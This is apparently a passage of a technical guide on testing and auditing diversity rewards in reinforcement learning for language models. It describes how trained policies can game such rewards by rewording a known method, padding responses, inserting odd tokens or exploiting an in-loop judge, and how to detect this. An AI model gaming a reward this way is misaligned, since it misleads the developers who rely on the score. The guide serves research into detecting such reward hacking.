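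Each rewrite needs checking, because a model asked to reword a solution may switch to another method or change almost nothing. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 text rewrites, uses two measurements to check for these problems. A language-model judge assesses whether the meaning stayed the same, and edit distance (roughly, the share of characters that changed) shows whether the text changed. Tran rejected embedding similarity as the second measurement because it correlated with the judge's verdicts (rank correlation 0.57) and so would have added little independent information.

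Tran also ran a control with rewrites that deliberately changed the content. The judge rated these equivalent 15% of the time, compared with 67% for the rewrites meant to keep the meaning. For a test of approaches, the matching control is a set of rewrites that switch method, which the checker should reject. A person should still read a sample, because Tran's judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

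### Comparing the two sets of distances

In mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that even the mildest rewrites, local changes to wording and notation, made pairs that used the same approach score as further apart than pairs that used different approaches. This happened with two common detectors, two-word overlap and embedding distance. Changing the presentation as well made little further difference.

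They reworded only the same-approach pairs. That is the right comparison for a policy that knows one method well and has barely begun to try another. But a policy can reword a new method too, so it's worth repeating the test with the different-approach pairs also reworded. If the detector then rates those pairs as further apart than the same-approach pairs, it does respond to approach, but less than it responds to wording.

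Embeddings do much better on some other tasks. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, had models write sets of four everyday sentences, each containing the same few required words. They then replaced some sentences with paraphrases of the others. In the table, A* and A** are paraphrases of A, and higher scores mean more diversity.

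| Score | A, B, C, D | A, A*, B, C | A, A*, B, B* | A, A*, A**, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus Self-BLEU, three-word runs | 79.53 | 73.37 | 64.24 | 63.32 |
| Mean embedding distance | 26.81 | 22.04 | 20.03 | 17.50 |
| Embedding distance to nearest neighbour | 20.09 | 12.44 | 3.09 | 9.54 |
| Entropy of two-word runs | 9.52 | 9.42 | 9.60 | 9.66 |

The first three scores fall as paraphrases replace new sentences. Entropy, which measures how evenly the two-word runs are spread, ends slightly higher than it began. The nearest-neighbour score is lowest when every sentence has a paraphrase in the set, and rises when B once again has none.

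A likely reason for the better result is that two unrelated sentences about a dog and a park share little beyond the required words, while two solutions to one mathematics problem share the whole problem. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector that passes on short sentences will pass on proofs. The test should also use the same encoder as the reward, because *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a benchmark of 21 embedding-based diversity measures, found that individual measures could give different results with another encoder.

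Zhang and colleagues also scored sentences that contained the required words but made no sense. These sentences had a mean embedding distance of 42.02, compared with 26.81 for sensible ones. No test of rewording would reveal that nonsense scores higher, so the reward still needs its quality check.

#### Separation instead of accuracy at a threshold

A detector's average score can move in the right direction even when the detector is unreliable on individual cases. Zhang and colleagues compared 200 original sets with their paraphrased versions. The average Self-BLEU score dropped by about a fifth, but the two ranges of scores overlapped heavily. The nearest-neighbour scores overlapped much less.

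Testing a diversity score by its accuracy at a cut-off, with everything above it counted as "different", repeats what Sağlam and Schmid describe as an "anti-pattern" in tests of plagiarism detectors. No cut-off suits every dataset, so researchers pick one after seeing the scores, and the choice can favour one detector over another. Accuracy at a cut-off also doesn't show how far apart the two groups are. The objection is even stronger for a diversity reward, which usually has no cut-off and rises with every increase in distance.

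Sağlam and Schmid report the difference between the medians and the gap between the middle halves of the two distributions. The medians can differ noticeably even when the middle halves overlap. For one C++ assignment, GPT-4's rewrites had a median similarity to their sources 9.9 points above that of unrelated programs, but the lower quartile of the rewrites was 5.9 points below the upper quartile of the unrelated programs.

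They also use Cliff's delta, which for this test would be

δ = P(different-approach distance is larger) − P(reworded distance is larger)

where each probability refers to one randomly chosen pair of each kind. A value of 1 means complete separation, 0 means no overall tendency, and a negative value means that rewording usually scores higher. Sağlam and Schmid treat anything below 0.147 as negligible and anything from 0.7 as very large.

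If there are no ties, δ is twice the area under the ROC curve (AUC) minus one, so published AUCs can be converted to δ for comparison. On 100 random pairs of programs, Jangra and Muresan found that the code embedding agreed with language-model judges at an AUC of 0.709 (δ = 0.42) and the dependence graphs at 0.657 (δ = 0.31). Nobody had disguised these programs, so both detectors would probably do worse against deliberate rewording. In a separate comparison, training the embedding on 14,195 judged pairs raised its AUC only from 0.686 to 0.727.

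### Different approaches that share most of their text

A detector can also miss a real change of approach because the surrounding text is the same. The 61.2% median word overlap in Lee and colleagues' solutions roughly indicates how common this is. For each word in a solution, they calculated the share of all correct solutions to that problem that contain it, then averaged these shares over the solution's words and then over the solutions. If a problem has four correct solutions, a word found in all of them counts as 1 and a word found in only one counts as 0.25. Ordinary words such as "the" and symbols such as "=" raise the figure, so it doesn't mean that 61.2% of each solution is routine set-up.

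The amount of text that solutions share can help identify the problems where a diversity score is less reliable. Lee and colleagues split the problems at the median amount of shared text, and both two-word overlap and embedding distance were substantially worse at telling approaches apart on the half with more. Some of that difference may arise because problems whose solutions share many words may also have more similar approaches.

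*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has a small example of the same effect. A long sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a copy that added "very well". When one of the two sentences was negated, so that they contradicted each other, the similarity was 0.98. Likewise, a solution that uses a derivative instead of completing the square may differ from the original in only two or three lines.

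Zhang and Lu (2026) measured both errors together for programs in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*. In one group of pairs, the two programs looked alike but worked differently, such as matrix multiplications with their loops in a different order. In another group, each pair was one algorithm written in two ways, such as a depth-first search with and without recursion. The table shows the average similarity scores, and all the pairs in it produce similar results.

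| Detector | Different behaviour, similar code | Same behaviour, different code |
|---|---|---|
| CrystalBLEU (token overlap) | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Jina code embedding | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 embedding | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Comparison of outputs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BehaveSim | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The token and embedding scores rank the groups in reverse order, and comparing outputs can't separate the groups at all. BehaveSim, Zhang and Lu's own method, records the partial solutions a program produces as it runs, such as the order in which it visits the nodes of a tree. It then aligns two of these sequences and measures the distance between them.

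BehaveSim's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because BehaveSim measures behaviour and Zhang and Lu sorted the pairs by behaviour. Many programmers would also say that two matrix multiplications with reordered loops use the same approach. The result is still good evidence against the other detectors, because their errors on the recursive and non-recursive searches don't depend on defining similarity by behaviour.

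Giving less weight to words that appear in most correct solutions could help with ordinary answers, but it would also increase the reward for rewording the set-up, because a condition restated in unusual words would no longer count as shared. Any such change would require repeating the rewrite test.

### Ranking sets by their number of approaches

A diversity reward often depends on a whole group of answers, so Lee and colleagues also tested scores on sets. In their concordance test, they compared two equal-sized sets of answers to the same problem, one of which covered one more approach than the other, and measured how often the score ranked the set with more approaches higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

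The researchers sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of three models, kept the correct ones and had GPT-5.2 group them by approach. They made 500 comparisons per problem. The main test used sets of four solutions, spread as evenly as possible over the approaches. The table adds the number of pairs within each set that differ in approach, which follows from this even spread.

| Approaches compared | Different-approach pairs, narrower set | Different-approach pairs, broader set | Problems available per model |
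|---|---|---|---|
| One against two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 102 to 178 |
| Two against three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 92 to 112 |
| Three against four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 57 to 60 |

The existing scores did well when comparing one approach against two, but their concordance dropped substantially in the other two comparisons. The pattern was the same with sets of six, longer n-grams and four other encoders. RPD, a more elaborate score that splits solutions into reasoning steps and compares the steps' embeddings, did no better than two-word overlap when Lee and colleagues compared single pairs.

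Lee and colleagues conclude that these scores detect coarse contrasts but miss finer ones. Part of the drop, however, comes from the number of pairs that change. Going from one approach to two adds four different-approach pairs, while each later step adds only one. A score based on average distance therefore has a signal a quarter as large at each later step, even if its pairwise distances are equally good throughout. This still matters for training, because a reward that averages distances would give a policy little for adding a third approach.

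Good concordance when comparing sets with one approach against sets with two is also weaker reassurance than it seems. The single-approach sets contained ordinary solutions, which tend to resemble each other, but a trained policy may produce four dissimilar wordings of one method. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) used a better design. Crowdworkers wrote sets of responses with either high or low diversity of content, and were encouraged to vary their wording in both. A developer can do the same by filling the single-approach sets with deliberate rewrites.

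### Keeping the best of many rewrites

All of these tests use typical rewrites, but training reinforces whichever ones score highest. Here is an invented example. Different-approach pairs have an average distance of 0.34, reworded pairs average 0.31, and the best of 16 rewrites reaches 0.48. With λ at 0.5, a correct answer earns:

| Answer | Distance | Reward when correct |
|---|---|---|
| New approach, ordinary wording | 0.34 | 1.17 |
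| Known approach, typical rewrite | 0.31 | 1.155 |
| Known approach, best of 16 rewrites | 0.48 | 1.24 |

On average, the new approach's distance is 0.03 greater than a rewrite's. If the known approach never fails, the new one earns more than a typical rewrite as long as it succeeds at least 98.7% of the time. Its distance is 0.14 less than the best rewrite's, so it earns less than that rewrite even if it never fails.

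The policy can also find a good wording for the new approach. If the best of 16 rewrites of the new approach scores 0.51, the advantage of 0.03 returns, but the new approach would have to succeed 98.8% of the time to be worth using. The detector's reward would then depend almost entirely on wording, whichever approach the policy uses.

Sixteen rewrites is also a small search. If the distances follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation in the invented example is about 0.10. The best of 100 would then average around 0.55 and the best of 1,000 around 0.62. Plotting the best score against the number of rewrites shows whether it is levelling off.

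Sağlam and Schmid's experiments with Mossad show how much a detector's test results can depend on whether the attack searched against that detector. Copies made against plain JPlag had a median similarity of about 74% once normalisation and match merging were turned on, but Mossad still reached its 25% target when it searched against JPlag with both defences on. A developer who had tested only the first set of copies wouldn't have known that Mossad could reach the target.

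Choosing the best rewrite separately for each answer may overstate the risk, because a policy has to learn habits that work across many problems. In a fairer test, the developer picks the rewriting style that raises distances most on half the problems, then measures its effect on the other half. The developer should also choose several rewrites that are far from each other, because eight rollouts that all adopt the same odd style won't earn a group-based reward. If the detector is a language-model judge whose scores vary randomly, the developer should score the selected rewrites again to separate repeatable errors from chance ones.

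### Sample size, labellers and the limits of a pass

A smaller average advantage takes more pairs to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.10, detecting an advantage of 0.03 with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 175 independent pairs of each kind. Detecting an advantage of 0.10 takes about 16. A detector whose advantage only shows up in hundreds of pairs is unlikely to be a good reward, so a modest test is enough to reject it.

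Pairs from the same problem aren't independent, so the number of problems matters more than the number of pairs. Lee and colleagues' 500 comparisons per problem reuse the same 32 or fewer solutions. To calculate a margin of error, a developer should resample whole problems. Setting some problems aside for the final test also helps, because choosing an encoder, a normalisation rule and a value of λ on the problems used for that test will make the chosen combination look better than it is.

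People should label at least the pairs that decide the result, with two people labelling each pair and disputed pairs scored separately. A language model can label the rest once the developer has calibrated it, as long as it isn't the detector under test or a closely related model. Labels for whether two programs behave the same can't replace labels for whether they use the same approach. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes LoCaL, a set of 3,117 pairs of Python programs that includes similar-looking code with different behaviour. It can help expose detectors that rely on surface form, but two correct answers to the same task usually behave alike even when their approaches differ.

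Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it. If a mild rewrite scores higher than a new approach, the detector already rewards something the policy can easily produce. A pass covers only the rewrites that the developer thought of or that one rewriting model produced, and the policy may find others. The policy's answers will also drift away from those in the test during training.

A developer could go further and make the rewrite test part of the reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar approach for tasks where a model must work out a logical rule from examples. Models trained with an ordinary checker learned to list the answer for each example instead of stating a rule. Checking the same output on a logically equivalent version of the task exposed this, and using that check during training eliminated it. For a diversity reward, a separate model could rewrite both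 answers in one plain style before the detector compares them, and the policy would be rewarded only for the remaining distance. This is untested, and the policy could also learn to exploit the rewriting model.

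## Checking a trained policy for reworded repetition

A detector that passes its tests before training can still misjudge the answers that training produces, so the developer also needs to audit the trained policy. The audit should establish whether the policy uses more approaches than it would have without the diversity reward, and whether any rise in its difference score came from different approaches or only from different wording. The developer has to plan the audit before training starts, because a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) can't be recovered later if the run didn't save it.

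### Checkpoints, a control and suitable problems

The first checkpoint should be the untrained policy, and the next few should follow closely. When Lee and colleagues trained a policy against a judge, the in-loop and held-out judges' coverage scores swapped order within the first few steps. A developer who saved a checkpoint every 50 steps would have seen only the scores from after the swap.

The developer also trains a control policy rewarded only for quality, using the same prompts, sampling settings and number of steps, to separate the effect of the novelty reward from the narrowing of outputs that GRPO causes on its own.

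It's worth comparing the two policies at equal accuracy as well as at equal training steps. Coverage keeps falling during training, so a policy that learns more slowly can look more varied. On the 3-billion-parameter model, for example, DQO had slightly higher coverage than GRPO but lower single-attempt accuracy (26.5% against 27.8%).

The audit needs problems with several workable approaches. Lee and colleagues filtered three collections, keeping only problems with at least three approaches that a 4-billion-parameter model could carry out. The filter kept 48.6% of the olympiad problems and 32.9% of the competition problems used for training, but only 9 of 1,319 grade-school problems. It also drops problems with short solutions, which probably lowers the grade-school figure. Even so, an audit on grade-school word problems would find very little.

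### Sampling and grouping the answers

For each problem and checkpoint, the developer samples answers at a fixed temperature, discards the wrong ones and compares equal numbers of correct ones. Lee and colleagues drew 64 answers at temperature 1.0 and estimated coverage for sets of 16 correct answers. The numbers have to match because an approach that accounts for 5% of correct answers has a 56% chance of appearing among 16 of them and a 95% chance among 60.

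A held-out judge then groups the answers by approach. Lee and colleagues gave their judge at most eight answers at a time, took one representative from each group, and had the judge group the representatives. Each answer got its representative's final label. This keeps each request short, but one mistake about a representative mislabels its whole group.

They grouped each policy's answers separately. A stricter check would mix the answers from all checkpoints and the control, hide where each came from, and group them together. One set of labels would then cover every checkpoint, so the developer could see which approaches had disappeared. The judge should also name each group, as the prompt in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* requires. If one group is called "completing the square" and another "vertex form", a reader will suspect they are the same.

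People should read a sample of answer pairs from the late checkpoints, where the answers differ most from those used to calibrate the judge. The sample should include both pairs the judge grouped together and pairs it separated, because correcting its estimate requires both error rates. Suppose the judge groups 60% of pairs together, and readers find that 5% of those pairs use different approaches and 30% of the separated pairs use the same one. The corrected share of same-approach pairs is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 69%.

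### Finding where the score and coverage part

The developer then plots the rewarded score and cov@N against training steps for both the rewarded policy and the control, and looks for the point where the score holds steady or rises while the rewarded policy's coverage drops below the control's. The quickest way to find out what the policy learned is to read answers from the checkpoints on either side of that point.

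*Forty Shades of Blue* reports two cases where training with MoDA raised the embedding distance between responses but lowered a separate classifier's score for how different they were. MoDA's reward used embedding distance, and the classifier was added for evaluation. On NoveltyBench, GLM-4-9B's embedding distance rose from 0.408 to 0.521, while the classifier's score fell from 0.544 to 0.502. When Llama-3.1-8B proposed research hypotheses, embedding distance rose from 0.207 to 0.324, and the classifier's score fell from 0.469 to 0.410.

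The classifier learned from labels based on only the first 200 tokens of each response, so it can't prove that variety was lost. But the disagreement is a good reason to read the outputs. Averaging over the evaluation's four open-ended tasks hides the disagreement, because the classifier's average rose slightly for GLM-4-9B and didn't change for Llama. The developer should therefore plot each kind of task separately.

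### Splitting a rise in the score into its parts

Once every answer has an approach label, simple arithmetic shows where a higher average distance came from. Each pair of answers either shares an approach or doesn't. Adding up the distances for both kinds of pair and dividing by the total number of pairs gives

mean distance = s × D_same + (1 − s) × D_diff

where s is the share of pairs with the same approach, D_same is their average distance, and D_diff is the average distance between answers with different approaches. The share s also gives coverage for two answers, because cov@2 is 2 − s.

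Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | s | D_same | D_diff | Mean distance | cov@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 1.50 |
| After training | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 1.25 |

The score rises by 0.125 even though the share of different-approach pairs halves. To divide up the rise, Lee and colleagues use weights halfway between the two checkpoints:

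change = mean s × change in D_same + (1 − mean s) × change in D_diff + change in s × (mean D_same − mean D_diff)

Each "mean" is the average of the values before and after training. In the example, the mean of s is 0.625, so the three parts are:

- Same-approach pairs moving apart: 0.625 × 0.25 = +0.156
- Different-approach pairs moving apart: 0.375 × 0.05 = +0.019
- The changed mix of pairs: 0.25 × (0.325 − 0.525) = −0.050

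They add up to 0.125, so the halfway weights leave nothing unassigned. Weights from the start of training would give 0.125, 0.025 and −0.075, which add up to only 0.075 and leave 0.050 unassigned.

Same-approach pairs account for 125% of the rise here. The figure can exceed 100% because the change in the mix of pairs had the opposite effect. Percentages like this, including the 80.6% that Lee and colleagues found for DIVER's textual score, should always be reported with s, because uniform rewording can also produce a high percentage. In the example, same-approach pairs make up 62.5% of the total on average and moved apart five times as far as the others, so the rewording was concentrated in them.

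The same calculation can compare the rewarded policy with the control. If the control ends with s at 0.75 and both distances unchanged, its mean is 0.275. The rewarded policy scores 0.200 higher, entirely because the distances grew, so the reward changed the wording and had no effect on the mix of approaches. If the control instead ends with s at 0.90, its mean is 0.230 and the rewarded policy's lead is 0.245, of which 0.030 comes from a better mix. The reward then preserved some variety, although most of the lead still came from wording.

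This formula works only for scores that average distances over pairs of answers. For a determinant or a count of unique equations, the developer can instead check whether the score rises in sets of answers that all use the same approach.

### Cheap checks

Several checks need no judge and can run at every checkpoint. The developer can look for padding by cutting each response after its first final answer and recalculating the difference score. If most of the gain over the control disappears, the policy was earning its bonus with text after the solution. This check would have caught both padded responses printed in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*.

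Length is just as easy to track. The longest 5% of correct answers are worth plotting separately, because the policy may start padding in only a few responses. A stable length rules out heavy padding, but the policy may still be rewording its answers.

Unusual characters and languages need a separate check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models that inserted non-English tokens into stories when trained directly on their own verdicts. In the printed example, a string of underscores, a plus sign and a hash appear where the story should say how long a journalist has covered small-town oddities. The rest of the story is ordinary English, so a tool that identifies the language of a whole document would probably miss these symbols. Counting characters that are rare in the control's answers would catch them.

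Developers who train a policy on a novelty reward should compare each round's outputs with a fixed-size sample from earlier rounds, unlike R-Zero's duplicate rate, which was based on a growing archive. Li and colleagues also measured the average distance of R-Diverse's questions from the centre of their own round. The two measures work well together because if new outputs move away from old ones but not from each other, the policy has probably adopted a single new style.

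The most informative easy check is to recalculate the novelty score after normalising the answers or, for mathematics, after a separate model has rewritten every solution in one plain style. Comparing code instead of wording revealed repetition that R-Zero's penalty missed. If a gain disappears after normalisation, it came from surface changes, provided the normaliser preserves real differences in approach.

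Counting phrases such as "another approach" is less useful. Lee and colleagues counted them for the two models they had fine-tuned on sets of three solutions. On an ordinary prompt, the model trained on different approaches scored 3.10, but the model trained only on different formats still scored 2.18. A policy could also learn to write the phrase and then give the same answer again.

### Testing whether the variety is useful

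A policy can pass all these checks and still have gained nothing of value. Lee and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the benefit of trying different approaches from the benefit of making more attempts. For each problem, they gave a model several plans, each describing a different approach, and sampled many solutions that followed each plan. They built sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions, divided equally among one, two or four plans. Because they chose the plans at random, a solution was equally likely to be correct, on average, in every kind of set.

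They tested three ways of using a set of solutions. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Best-of-N takes the answer from the solution that a scoring model rates highest, where a solution's rating is the score of its weakest step. Pass@k, as before, counts a set as correct if at least one of its solutions is correct. The table gives accuracy for sets of 16 solutions, first with one approach per set and then with four.

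| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 58.1% → 64.9% | 45.0% → 57.4% | 65.2% → 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 67.0% → 72.7% | 46.5% → 54.9% | 72.6% → 78.8% |
| Pass@16 | 81.7% → 86.2% | 69.3% → 77.0% | 83.9% → 89.2% |

All nine gains are statistically significant. With voting, varying the approach could replace most of the sampling. Four Llama solutions that used four approaches reached 45.6%, slightly more than 16 solutions that used one. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, with 66.0% against 65.2%. This is probably because solutions with the same approach tend to fail in the same way, so extra votes repeat the mistake.

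These were the filtered plans that GPT-5.2 wrote. When GPT-4o-mini had to find its own approaches, the gains for 16 solutions shrank to 2.4 points for voting, 1.2 for best-of-N and 2.1 for pass@16, and the best-of-N gain was no longer significant. A trained policy also has to find its own approaches, so these smaller gains are the more realistic guide.

An auditor can adapt the experiment by grouping the policy's answers by approach, both correct and wrong, then building equal-sized sets that cover different numbers of approaches. The sets need the same average accuracy, or a rare approach that usually fails will make variety look harmful. It would also help to include sets that present one approach in several formats. If voting improves accuracy as much for those sets as for the sets with several approaches, the differences the judge labels don't matter for accuracy.

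#### Why pass@k can't certify diversity

A higher pass@k doesn't show that a policy has more approaches. Variety can raise the score, as the controlled experiment shows, but other things do too. In their mathematics experiments, Li and colleagues use pass@k as DARLING's measure of diversity, and Hu and colleagues treat it as a sign of how widely a policy explores.

One of those things is greater reliability. If a policy's only method for a hard problem succeeds 2% of the time, its pass@32 on that problem is 48%. Raising the success rate to 4% lifts pass@32 to 73% with no new approach. This may partly explain why every policy that Lee and colleagues trained with DIVER had a higher pass@32 than the untrained model despite covering fewer approaches.

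Pass@k can also rise while single-attempt accuracy stays the same. A policy that always solves three problems out of four and never solves the fourth scores 75% however many attempts it gets. Another policy might use only one method on each problem and slip in a quarter of its attempts. It would also score 75% on one attempt, but almost 100% on ten.

Something similar may have happened with DQO on grade-school mathematics. The DQO paper reports single-attempt accuracy of 76.3% for DQO and 76.8% for GRPO, but pass@10 of 91.2% for DQO and 87.9% for GRPO. Lee and colleagues' filter found several approaches for only 0.7% of such problems. Even if the filter missed many such problems because their solutions were short, new approaches probably don't explain most of DQO's 3.3-point lead in pass@10.

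With a very large number of attempts, a policy can also find the right answer by luck. Hu and colleagues report results for up to 1,024 attempts on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A policy that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of finding the answer at least once.

### How an audit can mislead

Lee and colleagues restricted their audit to problems that every checkpoint often solves. This makes the checkpoints comparable, but it removes the problems where a new approach would help most. Their fine-tuning experiment supports this, since on problems with several approaches, learning them helped more as difficulty increased. A second audit on harder problems could use smaller sets of correct answers. At a success rate of 5%, collecting 16 takes about 320 samples, while four takes about 80.

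A small sample can also miss a rare approach that the policy still uses. An approach used in 2% of correct answers has only a 28% chance of appearing in a sample of 16 correct answers. Before concluding that training has eliminated an approach, the developer should draw more answers for that problem, or ask the policy to use the approach and see whether it still can.

One training run per method is rarely enough. Coverage in the repeated 3-billion-parameter runs typically varied by about 0.1, so the gap between two single runs varies by about 0.14, and a gap below roughly 0.28 could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.1 would take about 16 runs of each method. Few developers can afford that many runs, so an audit can often rule out a large effect but not a small one.

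#### Judges with the same blind spots

A held-out judge may make the same mistakes as the in-loop judge, especially if the two come from the same model family or were trained on the same labels. Unrelated judges can also disagree about which policy is more varied. Among the four trained 3-billion-parameter policies, DIVER-ED had the highest coverage according to GPT-5.2 (1.884) and the lowest according to Claude Sonnet 5 (1.712), although both judges had matched 85% of the human labels. Both still scored every trained policy below the untrained one, and that result is more trustworthy because the judges agree on it.

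A judge without a definition of approach can be worse than no judge, because it may credit differences in wording and formatting that a detector of reworded repetition should ignore. The DQO paper asked GPT-4o-mini to score two models' responses for diversity without saying what should count. On grade-school mathematics, the judge gave DQO 0.5 and GRPO 0.2, citing varied stock phrases such as "Let's denote the total number" among its reasons. On everyday instructions, it credited DQO with more varied formatting.

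The researchers compared this judge's scores with people's on 18 prompts and describe the two sets as highly correlated. The correlation between the published scores is only about 0.41, although the judge and the people both usually favoured DQO. The people were asked only which model's responses were more diverse, so their agreement with the judge can't show that the responses differed in approach.

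#### Choosing checkpoints by the audit score

If a developer audits ten checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest coverage, part of its lead will be luck. If the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten equally good checkpoints will look about 0.08 better than it is. Repeating this over many training runs also selects for policies that happen to suit the held-out judge, so the judge gradually becomes part of the training process. The developer should choose a checkpoint on one set of problems and report its coverage on another, preferably with a judge that wasn't used to choose it.

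### Findings, causes and repairs

The repairs below are inferences from the experiments, and most of them would require another training run to confirm.

| Finding | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises and coverage falls below the control's | The reward pays for rewording | Return to a checkpoint from before the split and change the detector |
| Coverage falls equally in the rewarded policy and the control | GRPO is narrowing both, and the reward isn't preventing it | Try a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model |
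| The gain disappears when the text after the first final answer is cut | Padding | Include all the text in the quality check, or end responses at the answer |
| The gain disappears after normalisation | Renaming, reordering or changes of layout | Normalise answers before calculating the reward |
| New outputs differ from old ones but not from each other | The novelty reward favours one new style | Add recent outputs to the archive and compare answers within each group |
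| The in-loop judge's count holds up while the held-out judge's count falls | The policy is exploiting the in-loop judge | Have people label the pairs on which the judges disagree, then retrain or replace the in-loop judge |
| Coverage rises, but sets with more approaches gain nothing from voting | The judge is splitting one approach, or the new approaches usually fail | Read the groups and measure how often each approach succeeds |
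| Pass@k rises and coverage doesn't | Familiar methods have become more reliable, or mistakes less repetitive | Report a gain in accuracy, not in diversity |
| The result changes with the seed or the judge | The effect is smaller than the measurement error | Add training runs and human labels before drawing a conclusion |
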